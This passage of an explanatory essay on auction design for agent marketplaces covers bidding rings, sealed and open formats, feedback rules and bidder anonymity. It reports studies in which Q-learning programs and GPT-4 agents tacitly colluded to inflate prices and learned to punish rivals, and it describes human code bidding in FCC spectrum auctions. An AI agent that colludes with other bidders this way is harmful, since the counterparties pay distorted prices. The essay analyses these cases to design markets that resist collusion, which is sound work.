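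A ring that knows nothing about registration can still work if the auction shows each offer with its account number. A tells the other members which number is its own. When an unfamiliar account takes the lead, they start bidding and push the price down to 60, so A gains nothing by using another account. If the screen shows only the leading price, they see 100, assume A is winning as planned, and stay out. The table shows when a ring that collects money only from the winner can eliminate all competition among its members, assuming the operator announces the winning account number afterwards.

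| Auction format | Accounts listed with owners' names | Account numbers listed | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, with the leading account shown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open, with only the price shown | Yes | Only if the ring can account for every number | No |
| Sealed second-price | Yes | Only if the ring can account for every number | No |

Two small changes can therefore make collusion harder. The operator can stop publishing the list of registered accounts and show the leading price without the account that bid it. Either change alone may achieve nothing. If the leader has to be visible, Marshall and Marx suggest a sealed second-price auction. They also recommend keeping the winner anonymous afterwards where possible. The American reverse auctions described earlier hide names during bidding but publish the winner's name after the award, so a cheat there would need a second company,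 not just a second account.

Bidders may infer information that the operator hides. At an early American auction of radio spectrum, the Federal Communications Commission planned to show bidders' account numbers but not their names. Bidders identified one another by watching who entered and left the bidding booths and comparing that with when bids appeared. The timing of software agents' bids could identify them in the same way. Bidders in other spectrum auctions used the last digits of their bids as signals, a tactic relevant to the later discussion of anonymity.

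These rules work only against certain rings. A ring that can also collect money from members that lose, or settle its payments beforehand, needs no information from the auction. Marshall and Marx expect the rules to have little effect on large cartels whose members deal with each other constantly, and more effect on loose groups that form for a sale and settle up the same day. Even where the table has "No", a ring may still collude in some weaker form. Hidden second accounts can also cause problems. Russian oil and gas lease auctions required at least two registered bidders. Many auctions with exactly two ended after a single bid, apparently because one company had registered twice or arranged for someone else to register.

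### Ending an open auction with sealed bids

An open auction lets bidders learn from one another's offers, which can be useful when nobody is sure what the item is worth. An operator can keep some of that benefit, while making it easier for members of a bidding ring to cheat on one another, by starting with open bidding and finishing with a sealed round. In the Anglo-Dutch auction, named by the economist Paul Klemperer, open bidding continues until two bidders remain, and each then makes a binding, sealed final offer.

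The sealed round puts seller A back in the position Robinson described, where it must either bid high and risk losing the order or bid low and give up the profit. But if B has to stay in the open stage to reach the final, A sees it there and can bid lower in the sealed round. If B plans to cheat, it has a better chance of surprising A when the operator lets bidders make their first offer in the sealed round.

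A platform in Dakar, Senegal, worked in this second way. Houde, Johnson and colleagues built it with the government to find trucks for households that needed their latrine pits emptied, and they describe it in *Imperfect Competition and Sanitation* (2025). The platform invited between 5 and 21 operators to bid by text message, and the lowest bid after an hour won. Between 2013 and 2016 it ran 5,162 auctions and chose the format of each at random. Half were sealed throughout. In the other half, the platform announced the lowest bid so far every 15 minutes and again ten minutes before the end, but kept any bids after that secret.

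The hybrid was slightly more expensive, with winning bids about 290 CFA francs higher on average, or roughly 1% of a typical price of 25,800. It also produced more undercutting. Ties were 9 percentage points less common than in sealed auctions, and winning bids were 7 points less likely to be exactly 25,000 or 30,000, the two customary prices. Some operators waited for the last announcement and then bid 24,000 against a standing offer of 25,000. They learned from the announcement that they had a bid to beat, but also how little they needed to take off, which may be why more undercutting did not bring lower prices.

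The experiment doesn't show whether a hybrid auction beats a fully open one, because the platform never ran a fully open auction. It does suggest that the choice between sealed and hybrid bidding matters much less than who is bidding. Houde and his colleagues classed only ten of the 39 most active operators as competitive, based on their habits. In a simulation where every invited operator bid as those ten did, the average winning bid fell by about 3,000 francs, ten times the difference between the sealed and hybrid formats.

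### Coordination from one sealed round to the next

In the fully sealed auctions in Dakar, operators couldn't see rival bids until the end and didn't know who else the platform had invited. Even so, 53% of winning bids were exactly 25,000 or 30,000 francs, and 24% of auctions with more than one bid ended in a tie. The earliest bid won a tie, so an operator could raise its chance of winning by as much as 20% by bidding slightly less, but most chose not to. Operators could match prices without seeing one another's bids because they already knew the customary prices from the city's truck garages, where a trade association controlled what customers paid. In a neighboring municipality outside the association's control, prices were 40% lower.

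Houde and colleagues interpret the round bids as tacit collusion but accept that bidders may simply have been unsophisticated. Habit or the convenience of banknotes could explain some of the bids. Collusion still seems the better explanation, though the bids alone cannot prove it. Each active operator had hundreds of invitations to learn from, and the winning bids of 24,000 and 29,000 show that customers could pay such amounts.

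Sealed bidding generally can't prevent coordination across rounds because it only delays the detection of cheating by one round. An agent that breaks a collusive agreement wins one order before the others find out, and they can retaliate in the next auction. Agents that trade with the same rivals every few minutes can easily tolerate such a short delay. How soon they detect cheating depends partly on the results the operator announces after bidding closes, which the next section covers.

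Studies of learning algorithms in sealed first-price bidding have produced conflicting results. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) cites work by Banchio and Skrzypacz in which two Q-learning programs, bidding repeatedly for items of equal value to both, learned to collude in first-price auctions. But in *Algorithmic collusion and the minimum price Markov game*, Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2025) simulated procurement in which the lowest price wins, and found the rule generally resilient to tacit coordination that nobody had engineered.

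*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* (Tolety, 2025) tested language models in repeated Dutch auctions, where the price moves steadily in the bidders' favor until one of them accepts it. The price falls when bidders are buying, but here a platform posts payouts to the bidders, so the offer presumably rises, and agents are paid more if they all hold out. The first acceptance ends the auction, so the other agents can't retaliate until the next one. A Dutch auction resembles a sealed first-price auction in this respect, and any collusion has to depend on what the agents expect in later rounds.

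The models could not communicate, yet in small auctions they systematically obtained prices above the competitive level. Some coordinated on a particular moment to accept, while others waited patiently, consistent with the incentives the theory describes. Prices returned to competitive levels as the number of bidders grew, which fits the earlier calculation that collusion is harder to sustain in larger groups.

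Tolety concludes that changing a market's structure can do more to prevent collusion than limiting the models' capabilities. If a marketplace already uses sealed bids, attracting more bidders may be the better next step, but only those that actually bid will help. The Dakar platform invited an average of 13 operators to each auction, and the auctions that received any bids received an average of about 2.4.

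### Trusting whoever opens the bids

Hiding bids from rivals means bidders have to trust the operator. Marshall and Marx acknowledge that withholding information gives a corrupt auctioneer more room to cheat, but think automation largely solves the problem by removing the human who takes the bids. Automation is less reassuring on a private marketplace, where the company that writes the software may also profit from the result.

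In the earlier example with bids of 64, 70, 75 and 90, the winner of a sealed second-price auction should receive 70. An operator buying for itself could claim that the second-lowest bid was 65 and save 5, and the winner could not check. Under first-price rules the winner receives its own bid of 64, so the operator cannot lower the payment by misreporting the second-lowest bid.

*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) generalizes this difference. It calls an auction credible if the operator cannot profit from breaking its rules in ways that no individual bidder could detect. No auction that maximizes the operator's revenue can be credible and sealed while also making truthful bidding each bidder's best choice. A sealed first-price auction lacks truthful bidding, an open auction is not sealed, and a sealed second-price auction is not credible. Of the two sealed formats, the first-price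 auction is also the one that better resists a ring in a single round.

Credibility in this sense does not rule out leaks. An operator could still show the bid of 64 to a favored seller, which would then bid 63. Llorente-Saguer and Zultan cite an experiment in which first-price auctions lost their revenue advantage over second-price ones when there was a real chance that one bidder's bid would leak to the other. Leaks to a ring would be worse, because if seller A could see the bids arriving and revise its own before the deadline, it could respond to a cheat at once, as in an open auction.

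A commit-and-reveal scheme prevents such leaks without requiring anyone to trust the operator. Each bidder combines its bid with a long random number and runs the two through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. The bidder submits only the fingerprint before the deadline. Afterwards it reveals the bid and the random number, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint to check that the bid has not changed. Without the random number, a rival could compute the fingerprints of all 41 whole-number bids from 60 to 100 and look for a match.

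A bidder that regrets its bid may refuse to reveal it, so these schemes usually require a deposit that the bidder loses if it refuses. In the basic version, every losing bid also becomes public at the end, which helps a ring that meets again catch members who cheated. To avoid this, bidders can encrypt their bids with a key that the operator splits among several independent parties, so that no single party can read a bid early. More elaborate systems calculate the winner and price from the encrypted bids and publish a mathematical proof that the result is correct, without revealing the losing bids.

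Cryptography can also help a ring. If the operator posts the fingerprints as they arrive, B can prove to A before the deadline that it has bid 100 as agreed, by showing A its bid and random number to check against the posted fingerprint. B can then no longer cheat in secret unless it has a second account or can still replace its bid. Cryptographers call an auction "receipt-free" if bidders cannot prove to others what they bid. An operator that wants sealed bids to make rings unstable needs that property as well as secrecy.

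## What bidders are told after each auction

Sealed bidding keeps bids secret only until the deadline. What the operator reports afterwards affects how quickly colluding bidders who meet again in later auctions can detect that one of them broke their agreement, and how well honest bidders learn to compete.

Suppose seller A wins an order with a bid of 64, against 70 from B, 75 from C and 90 from D. If the operator tells C only that it lost, C can infer only that somebody bid 75 or less. The operator could also tell C that A won. It could publish the winning bid of 64, which would show C how low it had to go, or it could publish all four bids with names. *Should Auctions Be Transparent?* (Bergemann and Hörner, 2010) gives examples from real markets. Auctions of mineral rights on US government land revealed only the winner's identity, and London's bus-route auctions revealed the winner's identity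 and bid. Kumatori published all the bids with the bidders' names.

Theory mostly favours telling bidders little. But in experiments with learning algorithms, disclosing one extra number after each auction almost eliminated collusion. This result depends on how the algorithms use that number.

### Bid rotation and the winner's name

When four sellers all bid 100 and the buyer picks one at random, any of them might win, so the sellers learn little from the winner's name about whether one of them secretly bid 99. In a bid rotation, the members agree in advance who will win each auction. If the operator announces that B won when it was A's turn, every member knows at once that B cheated, even without seeing the bids.

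Rotation does require more patience than sharing orders at random. The member with the strongest reason to cheat is the one that won the previous order, because its next turn is three rounds away. It can take the current order for a profit of nearly 40, after which everyone competes and profits disappear, or it can wait. Waiting is at least as good if

$$40\,(\delta^3+\delta^7+\delta^{11}+\dots)=\frac{40\,\delta^3}{1-\delta^4}\;\ge\;40$$

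which holds when $\delta$ is at least 0.82. With random sharing and immediate publication of all bids, the figure was 0.75. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, make the same comparison for two bidders and get about 0.62 for rotation and 0.5 for equal sharing. A member that cheats on a rotation raises its chance of winning from zero to one, whereas one that cheats on equal sharing between two starts from a half, so rotation offers the bigger temptation. In exchange, the ring needs far less information. Under second-price rules, which protect a ring from cheats even in a single auction, it hardly needs patience either.

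Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn (2004) studied auctions in which bidders had private valuations and the winner's identity was the only thing they all observed. Winners' names are especially useful to a bidding ring when costs vary from order to order, because members can track who owes whom an order. For example, a seller with an idle truck can take an order out of turn, and the others know that it owes them a later one.

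Hiding the winner's name does not stop a simple rotation. With two bidders it hides nothing, since the loser knows the other won. Four sellers can also rotate, even if each learns only its own result. They all bid 100 for the first order, and whoever wins sits out the next three. The others keep bidding 100 until each has won once, and from then on each seller takes every fourth order. If one cheats, the seller whose turn it was can still retaliate, though the others find out only when prices fall. Bergemann and Hörner accept that patient bidders can rotate even under the most restrictive feedback.

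### Why low-cost sellers hide when bids are public

The theoretical case for telling bidders little therefore doesn't depend on stopping rotation. Bergemann and Hörner exclude rotation from their model by assuming that bidders act only on their beliefs about one another's valuations, and ask whether disclosure reduces revenue even when nobody is enforcing a collusive agreement.

The model has buyers, but it works the same way for sellers. Suppose each of the four sellers has a cost of either 60 or 90 that never changes and that its rivals don't know. They compete for a series of orders, each in a first-price auction. High-cost sellers bid 90. A low-cost seller could also bid 90 and win one order in four, for an average profit of 7.5 per auction, or it could bid 89 and make 29.

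If the operator publishes all bids, a bid of 89 reveals that the seller has low costs. Any other low-cost seller then knows that it has a serious rival, and competition between the two drives the price down to 60. Low-cost sellers may therefore prefer to bid 90 and hide their costs. When they do, the buyer overpays, and a high-cost seller often gets work that a low-cost one could have done. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because a bidder that reveals its low costs faces tougher terms from then on.

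If each seller learns only whether it won, a low-cost seller has no reason to hide its low cost. The three losers assume they lost through an unlucky draw, so the seller that bid 89 can do so again in the next round, and any other low-cost seller can do the same. Bergemann and Hörner prove that low-cost and high-cost bidders can't keep making the same bids as each other under this rule, and they construct an equilibrium in which the order always goes to a low-cost seller if there is one.

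In that equilibrium, the first winner gradually raises its price in later rounds to find out how much it can charge. Low-cost sellers that lost hold their bids constant and wait for the winner's price to rise past them. When the winner loses, it learns that it has a low-cost rival, and both bid 60 from then on. These slow price rises are a drawback of secrecy, because a winner that could see the losing bids would have no need to explore. As bidders become more patient, though, this drawback becomes negligible, and the buyer pays about as much per order as in a competitive one-off auction.

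With all bids public, low-cost sellers stop revealing themselves as soon as the chance $q$ that any given seller has low costs reaches

$$q \ge \frac{1}{1+N\delta}$$

where $N$ is the number of bidders. For four sellers and a $\delta$ of 0.9, that is about 22%. The threshold falls as $N$ rises, so within this model a bigger market makes hiding more likely, contrary to the usual effect of competition. The reason is that a strong bidder in a large group is more likely to face another strong one.

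When only the winning bid is published, one equilibrium is as good for the buyer as secrecy and another is as bad as full disclosure. The theory does not predict which one bidders will reach. Bergemann and Hörner cite a 2007 paper by Tu on just two auctions in a row, in which the seller earned the least when bidders learned only whether they had won and the most when the winning bid was published. Secrecy seems to have an advantage only when many auctions lie ahead, as they would for agents that trade all day.

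The model is narrow, since valuations take only two values and never change. Bergemann and Hörner could not show that their efficient equilibrium is the only one under secrecy, and they point out that bidders could use it as the punishment that sustains bid rotation. The reasoning still matters to an operator because it explains how public bids can raise prices without any conspiracy, when each seller prefers not to reveal that its costs are low.

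### When more feedback made bidding competitive

Banchio and Skrzypacz found the opposite effect in simulations with Q-learning. Two programs bid to buy an item worth 1 to each of them, choosing among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. Because the programs were buyers, collusion meant bidding low. They met in a million auctions, and Banchio and Skrzypacz repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Each program was told only whether it had won and what it earned.

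Second-price auctions ended up fully competitive, with average revenue of 0.95. First-price auctions raised 0.24, which corresponds to a collusion index of about 0.79. Standard theory does not predict a gap this large. The bidding programs had no memory of past auctions, so they could not have punished a rival for outbidding them or taken turns winning.

The explanation is in how they learned. Each program kept one estimate per bid, and after an auction it corrected only the estimate for the bid it had just made:

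$$Q(b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(b) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{b'} Q(b')\,\right]$$

This is the earlier formula without the situation $s$, where $b$ is the bid just made. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, an estimate settles at 100 times the average profit per auction.

If both programs bid 0.3, each wins half the time and earns 0.7 per win, an average of 0.35 per auction, so both estimates for 0.3 settle near 35. If the first program then tries 0.4 by chance, it wins every time and earns 0.6, so its estimate for 0.4 rises above 35 and it switches. The second program now loses whenever it bids 0.3. Its estimate for that bid falls until another bid has a higher estimate, and after trial and error it also reaches 0.4.

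Now each wins half the time at the higher price and earns only 0.30 per auction, so their estimates for 0.4 fall towards 30. But the first program has hardly bid 0.3 since it switched, so its estimate for that bid is still close to 35. The second program's estimate for 0.3 also stopped falling once it stopped making that bid. Eventually 0.3 has the highest estimate for both programs again. If they return to it at about the same time, each earns 0.35 per auction again and they stay there for a while.

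The programs never settle completely on one bid. In a run of 100 million auctions in which they never stopped experimenting, they moved up and down among several low bids. In a second-price auction, a winner has no reason to bring its bid back down, because it pays its rival's bid rather than its own.

Banchio and Skrzypacz then told each program the minimum bid to win. A loser learned the winning bid, and a winner learned the bid it had beaten. With that number a program can work out what every possible bid would have earned, and correct all its estimates at once. This is counterfactual updating:

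$$Q(b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(b) + \alpha\left[\,R(b) + \gamma \max_{b'} Q(b')\,\right] \quad \text{for every } b$$

Here $R(b)$ is the profit that bid $b$ would have made in that auction. In the drift example, once the rival bids 0.4, a bid of 0.3 would have earned nothing, and the program now records that zero after every auction. The leftover profit estimate for 0.3 therefore disappears, which removes the incentive to return to that bid.

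Bids also keep rising. The future term, $\gamma \max Q$, is the same for every bid, so it cancels out when the program compares two of them:

$$Q(b)-Q(b') \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\left[Q(b)-Q(b')\right] + \alpha\left[R(b)-R(b')\right]$$

Each program then keeps only a running average of what each bid would have earned in recent auctions. If its rival bids 0.4, a bid of 0.4 earns 0.30 on average and a bid of 0.45 earns 0.55, so the program moves up to 0.45. The rival does the same, and both bids climb to 0.9. They stop there because tying at 0.9 and winning outright at 0.95 both earn 0.05 on average. In effect, counterfactual updating prevented collusion by making the programs respond only to what each bid would earn immediately.

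In 2019, when Google moved the display auctions in its Ad Manager from second-price to first-price rules, it also began telling bidders the minimum bid they would have needed to win. Banchio and Skrzypacz treat this decision as support for their result, but it shows only that Google thought the information worth giving, not what happened to bids.

### Other algorithms and other settings

Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024) report in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* that some ad exchanges lost revenue after switching to first-price auctions, but that so much else changed at the time that nobody can isolate the cause. They doubt that it was collusion. They reproduced the low bids that Banchio and Skrzypacz found, but the pattern broke down when they gave the Q-learners different settings, and it disappeared when Q-learners faced other common learning algorithms.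 They propose instead that revenue fell because advertising agencies often maximise return on investment rather than profit. With few such bidders, a first-price auction raises less than a second-price one even when everybody is competing.

Rawat (2026) ran a much broader test in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, with six experiments on different kinds of bidding software. The four experiments with learning algorithms varied, among other factors, whether the programs could base their bids on the previous winning bid, as they could if an operator published it.

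Two of the four used Q-learning. The other two used contextual bandits, which estimate the profit from each bid given what they can observe and don't plan ahead. LinUCB favours bids whose profit is still uncertain, while Thompson sampling chooses bids using random draws from its current probability estimates. The remaining two experiments used budget pacing, which is closer to what large advertising platforms use. It scales bids up or down to spend an advertiser's budget at a steady rate. The table gives the change in average revenue.

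| Bidding software | Four bidders instead of two | First-price instead of second-price | Last winning bid visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed valuations | +21% | +1% (not significant) | +4% |
| Q-learning, changing valuations | +24% | −11% | −22% |
| LinUCB | +57% | −19% | Less than 6% either way |
| Thompson sampling | +21% | −9% | −7% |
| Budget pacing, first method | +54% | +9% | Not tested |
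| Budget pacing, second method | +37% | +29% | Not tested |

The number of bidders had the largest effect on revenue in all four learning experiments. Under budget pacing, budget size mattered more, but extra bidders still raised revenue substantially. No choice of auction format or feedback was nearly as dependable.

Showing the last winning bid has a much less consistent effect. When bidders' valuations were fixed, it raised revenue slightly, and the whole gain came from auctions without a reserve price (a minimum acceptable bid). When each bidder's valuation changed from round to round, it cut revenue by about a fifth, nearly as much as adding two bidders raised it.

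That drop may not reflect collusion, so it does not clearly support secrecy. A Q-learner that also tracks the last winning bid must fill in a table up to eleven times as large over the same 100,000 auctions, so it may have learned less well. Rawat ranks the factors without explaining the programs' behaviour, and uses "bid suppression" for low bids of any origin. The cause matters because the remedies differ. For example, programs managing a tight budget also bid low, and an operator that mistook this for collusion and switched to second-price auctions would lose revenue.

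One of Rawat's results contradicts Banchio and Skrzypacz. With fixed valuations, auctions raised less revenue when programs used counterfactual updating than when they updated one bid at a time. For an item worth 1, the difference was about 0.03 in first-price auctions and larger in second-price auctions. Rawat's bidders were already competing fairly hard. Their first-price auctions raised 0.82 on average, compared with 0.24 in the earlier study, so the feedback had far less collusion to undo. Half of Rawat's runs had four bidders, and the programs gave less weight to the future than in the earlier study. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that three bidders colluded less readily unless they gave the future more weight.

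Telling bidders the minimum bid to win may be a good remedy when a few similar Q-learners keep returning to low bids that no longer work. It has no proven benefit in markets where this doesn't happen.

### Agents that remember past bids

Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that their remedy, telling bidders the minimum bid to win, could backfire. Their programs used that figure only to correct their estimates and then discarded it. A program that stored the last few bids could respond to them, and could learn to punish a rival or take turns winning. In an auction with two bidders, the minimum bid to win is always the other bidder's bid, so the feedback that made programs without memory compete would give programs with memory perfect monitoring of each other's bids.

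Language-model agents can remember past auctions. In an appendix to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer describe an experiment in which pairs of GPT-4 agents, with no instructions to cooperate, bid against each other in repeated first-price auctions for an item worth the same to both. Before each bid, an agent saw a record of the last 100 auctions, including its own bids and profits and the lowest bid that would have won each one. It could also leave itself notes for the next round.

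Whether the agents bid low depended on one clause in their instructions. Both versions asked for the highest long-run profit and encouraged the agents to try many strategies. One version added that lower bids mean lower payments, and agents given it often bid well below the item's value and made an average profit of 11.5% of that value per auction. The other version added that higher bids are more likely to win, and agents given it bid roughly the full value and made 0.6%.

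So some language models still bid low with this feedback, though less than the Q-learners had without it. If two bidders shared the item for almost nothing, each would make 50% of its value. Measured against that benchmark, the collusion index is about 0.23 with the first reminder and close to zero with the second. The experiment can't show whether the feedback helped or hurt, because every agent received it. It is also small, with 24 runs of 300 auctions each, and the data date from March 2024. The three researchers later found that a newer model still set high prices in a separate pricing experiment, but they did not repeat the auctions.

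*AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Tai, 2026), a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, tested two Q-learning programs as sellers with no costs. They competed in sealed reverse auctions, bidding between 0 and 1 in steps of one sixth. Each program saw both bids from the previous round and could base its next bid on them. Competition would have brought the price down to one sixth. After 100,000 auctions, bids averaged about 0.6. Even the lowest bids were well above the competitive level, and 95% of the runs ended at 0.5 or more.

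The programs also appeared to have learned to retaliate. In the run that Tai describes in detail, both sellers were bidding two thirds. If one had dropped to one half, the other would have bid one sixth in the next round, wiping out most of the profit for both. Tai calls this evidence suggestive. This behavior fits the theory of punishment and differs from the cycling in Banchio and Skrzypacz, whose programs could not have reacted to a particular bid.

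Adding a third seller lowered the average bid to about one third. That was still twice the competitive price, but the collusion index fell from roughly 0.5 to 0.2.

Tai did not run the same auctions with the bids hidden, so the study does not prove that publishing the bids caused the collusion. The most useful experiment still to be run would give the same programs both a memory of past bids and counterfactual updating. Rawat's first experiment comes closest. It varied the two independently, and their combination was not among the ten largest influences on revenue. But those programs remembered only the winning bid, and most of them colluded little.

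An operator that publishes the minimum bid to win cannot control whether an agent uses it to correct its estimates or to watch a rival. An operator that supplies the bidding software, as Google does with Smart Bidding, has more control. It could run the counterfactual updating inside the tool and give the advertiser only the resulting bid, so that no bidder sees what a rival offered. Where bidders use other software, the number of regular bidders is the best guide to whether to publish the minimum bid. If there are only two, each learns the other's exact bid every time. If there are ten, each learns a single competing bid but not who made it, which is enough to show what a better bid would have earned but much less useful for checking whether members of a ring are keeping to their agreement.

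## Hiding who the bidders are

An operator that publishes bids after each auction can leave out the names, which makes it harder for a ring to single out a member that cheats. But bidders have often worked out who made which bid, and some seem to have wanted their rivals to know which bids were theirs.

### What names add

Some collusion needs no names at all. A cheated seller can start a price war without knowing whom to blame.

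A price war hurts every member of the ring, however, so the members would prefer a punishment that costs them less. This may be possible in a marketplace with several regions or products. Suppose A normally supplies the north, B the south, C the east and D the west, and B undercuts A in the north. If A can see that B did it, A can bid low in the south and leave the east and west alone. With names hidden, A knows only that one of its three rivals undercut it. If A picks a rival's region at random, it has a two-in-three chance of attacking an innocent seller, which may retaliate.

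Names also let a seller make an offer to a particular rival, such as staying out of the south as long as B stays out of the north. They help a ring keep track of whose turn it is to win, although a simple bid rotation can work without them.

Anonymity does not help when there are only two bidders, because the seller that did not make the low bid knows who did. The protection grows with the number of sellers that could plausibly have made a bid. If twenty sellers are registered but only two can deliver to the region, anonymity provides little protection.

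### Code bidding for American radio licences

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ran its early auctions of radio licences almost entirely in the open. It offered hundreds of local licences at once and took bids in rounds. After each round it published every bid with the bidder's name. Bidding stayed open on all the licences until a round passed without a new bid on any of them, so a company facing a rival's bids in one place could retaliate by bidding in another.

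*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) studies the sale of 1,479 licences between August 1996 and January 1997. Each local market had a number of up to three digits. Bids were in whole dollars and often ran to six or seven figures, so a bidder could put a market's number in the last three digits of a bid at almost no cost, a practice called code bidding.

US West and McLeod, for example, were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. McLeod also held the leading bid in Waterloo, Iowa, at $287,000. In round 59 US West, which had not been bidding for Waterloo, offered $313,378 for it, using the last three digits to refer to Rochester. McLeod took Waterloo back for $345,000 but bid for Rochester again three rounds after that warning. US West then offered $1,059,000 for Rochester and $62,378 for a licence in Marshalltown, Iowa,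 where McLeod was leading with $56,000. McLeod paid $69,000 to recover Marshalltown and gave up on Rochester.

These threatening bids cost US West nothing as long as McLeod outbid them. US West could make them only because the published names let it see which licences McLeod was leading. McLeod could then tell from the digits what it was being punished for.

Bidders could also signal to rivals without using a bid's final digits to name a market. NorthCoast and NextWave were bidding against each other for Canton, Ohio, when NorthCoast bid $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had been the high bidder for more than 100 rounds. NextWave paid $1,473,000 to get Harrisburg back and stopped bidding for Canton. The "011" did not refer to a market, but NorthCoast ended many of its bids that way as a kind of signature.

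Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids by computer, checked the candidates by hand and found 37 cases of retaliation. Bidders used codes in 23 of these cases, and in 12 of the 23 the retaliating company won the licence it wanted within five rounds. Retaliation without codes worked in 7 of 14 cases. Codes therefore made little visible difference to success, though the comparison is rough because they counted retaliation without codes only when the intention was clear.

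The cost to the government is harder to establish. Prices on the licences won through retaliation were not unusually low, and the estimated loss on them was $12 million to $18 million in an auction that raised over $2 billion. But six of the 153 bidders started 32 of the 37 bouts, and on licences open to companies of any size, those six paid an average of $2.52 per resident covered, while everyone else paid $4.34. Adjusting for local conditions and for Sprint, which paid unusually high prices, narrows the gap to $3.06 against $4.41. Cramton and Schwartz suspect that the threat of retaliation kept prices down even where nobody carried it out. That is plausible, but the six may also have been more patient or better at choosing markets. On licences reserved for small companies, where competition was stiffer, the two groups paid almost the same before any adjustment.

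### First the digits, then the names

The FCC first restricted the amounts bidders could enter. From its sixteenth auction onwards, they chose from a short menu, often of nine amounts, each a fixed step above the leading bid. This stopped them from writing codes in the digits of their bids, but they could still retaliate against one another.

*Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes a case from 2006. T-Mobile had long held the leading bid for a licence in Hawaii when Cavalier Wireless outbid it. T-Mobile immediately retook the lead in Hawaii and also bid for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had been leading. That was T-Mobile's only bid for Columbia in the auction. Cavalier took Columbia back and never bid for Hawaii again.

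The FCC had considered hiding bidders' names in that auction, depending on how much competition there was. It would publish everything if the bidders together qualified to bid for at least three times the spectrum on offer. The ratio was 3.04, so the names stayed public. An agent marketplace could use a similar test, though the ratio for a whole auction can be high even when some local markets have only two serious bidders.

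In its 2008 auction of the frequencies that analogue television was vacating, the FCC finally withheld bidders' names. After each round it showed only the leading bid on each licence. Bajari and Yeo compared this auction with the one in 2006 by looking for signs of retaliation, where a company that had just lost the lead on one licence to a rival then bid on another that the rival clearly wanted and the company had not pursued before. They found 38 episodes in 2006 and 17 in 2008 under their strictest definition, and 317 and 275 under their loosest. The 2008 auction had more than twice as many bids, so retaliation fell even more as a share of bidding.

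The evidence for anonymity is weak. Bidders in 2008 could not see whom they were displacing, so many of the 17 bouts were probably coincidences, and the 2006 count presumably includes coincidences too. The two auctions also sold different frequencies to a different mix of companies, and Verizon alone bought more than half of what the FCC sold in 2008. Bajari and Yeo do not treat their comparison as conclusive. They also found that bids well above the required minimum, which can intimidate rivals, almost disappeared in 2008. Anonymity explains little of that drop, because the menu of bid amounts had shrunk to between one and three per licence.

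Some bidders opposed the change. MetroPCS argued that small companies needed to know who else was bidding, because their lenders were reassured to see established companies value the same licences. Peter Cramton, who had helped to expose the code bids, wrote on behalf of AT&T that anonymity would make the auction less efficient. Since then, the FCC has still generally hidden bidders' names during its major spectrum auctions. In several of them, the auctioneer announces the price and bidders say only how many licences they want, so they don't choose bid amounts.

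### Two bidders for a lot of vegetables

Anonymity helps much less in thin markets like those on eNAM, the Indian government's online platform for farm produce. *Analysis of Supply Information, Code Bidding, and Efficiency in Repetitive Simultaneous Ascending Online Auctions* (Das, Sarkar and Jadhav, 2026) covers sales of eight vegetables at two eNAM markets in West Bengal. Traders bid openly for each lot, and the highest bidder pays its own bid unless the farmer rejects it and offers the lot again later. Each lot drew between one and seven bids. Seven of the 15 sets of bids for bitter gourd contained only two bids.

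Das and his co-authors use "code bidding" more loosely than the American studies do, to mean that traders signal an intention to split the market without communicating or using hidden digits. They report that the transaction data confirm this coordination, and attribute it to the small number of bidders and the supply information all traders share. Before bidding, a trader can see how many others are in the market and how much produce arrived and sold on recent days.

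The full bidding history is not public, so the evidence consists mainly of completed sales. Low prices in a market with two or three buyers could come from coordination or from a lack of competition. Either way, removing names from the screen would probably change little. Only approved traders may bid, and the same small group meets repeatedly, so each can usually guess who the other bidder is. Admitting more traders would make coordination harder and increase competition.

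### The price endings of Alberta's generators

Alberta's wholesale electricity market published anonymous bids for years, though market conditions made it hard to keep the bidders anonymous. In 2010, five companies owned about 75% of the non-wind generating capacity, and they competed every hour. A generator offered electricity in blocks, each with its own price of up to 999.99 Canadian dollars per megawatt-hour, and could change its prices until two hours before delivery. About ten minutes after each hour, the system operator published the Historical Trading Report, which listed every offer from that hour without names, and the names were published 60 days later.

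In August 2013 the province's market monitor alleged that large generators were using the report to push prices up. It said they "tagged" their offers with patterns that let rivals recognize whose offers they were. The monitor did not publish the patterns, but Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018), in *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, looked for them in the data.

TransCanada's pattern was the most elaborate. On the first of the month, its prices ended in 6 cents, 15 cents, 24 cents and so on, in steps of nine. The endings shifted the next day, and the cycle restarted every seven days. Between January 2011 and June 2013, 86.5% of its offers above $100 fitted the pattern. A rival that attributed every matching offer to TransCanada would have been right 82% to 87% of the time. The pattern might have started as internal bookkeeping, but TransCanada dropped it in the month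 the monitor published its allegation.

Capital Power sometimes priced a series of blocks exactly one dollar apart, for example from $936 to $942. It did this in about 10% of hours, and its prices tended to be higher in those hours. Most rivals that used this pattern to identify Capital Power's offers would have been right only about a third of the time, because ATCO's offers often looked similar. ATCO could rule out its own offers, so it would have been right 80% of the time.

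Companies could sometimes identify a bidder without looking for a pattern. Every high-priced block of exactly 230 or 270 megawatt-hours came from TransAlta, and block sizes like these may simply reflect the capacity of a power station. The system operator also published the output of each generating unit in real time, which gave companies another way to identify bidders.

### Whether rivals used what they could see

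A company that can recognise a rival does not necessarily collude with it. Brown and his co-authors looked for reactions in the first hour when the report made them possible. Offers for 5 to 6 a.m. appeared at about 6:10. Companies had to give two hours' notice of changes, so they could first respond in their offers for 9 to 10 a.m., four hours later.

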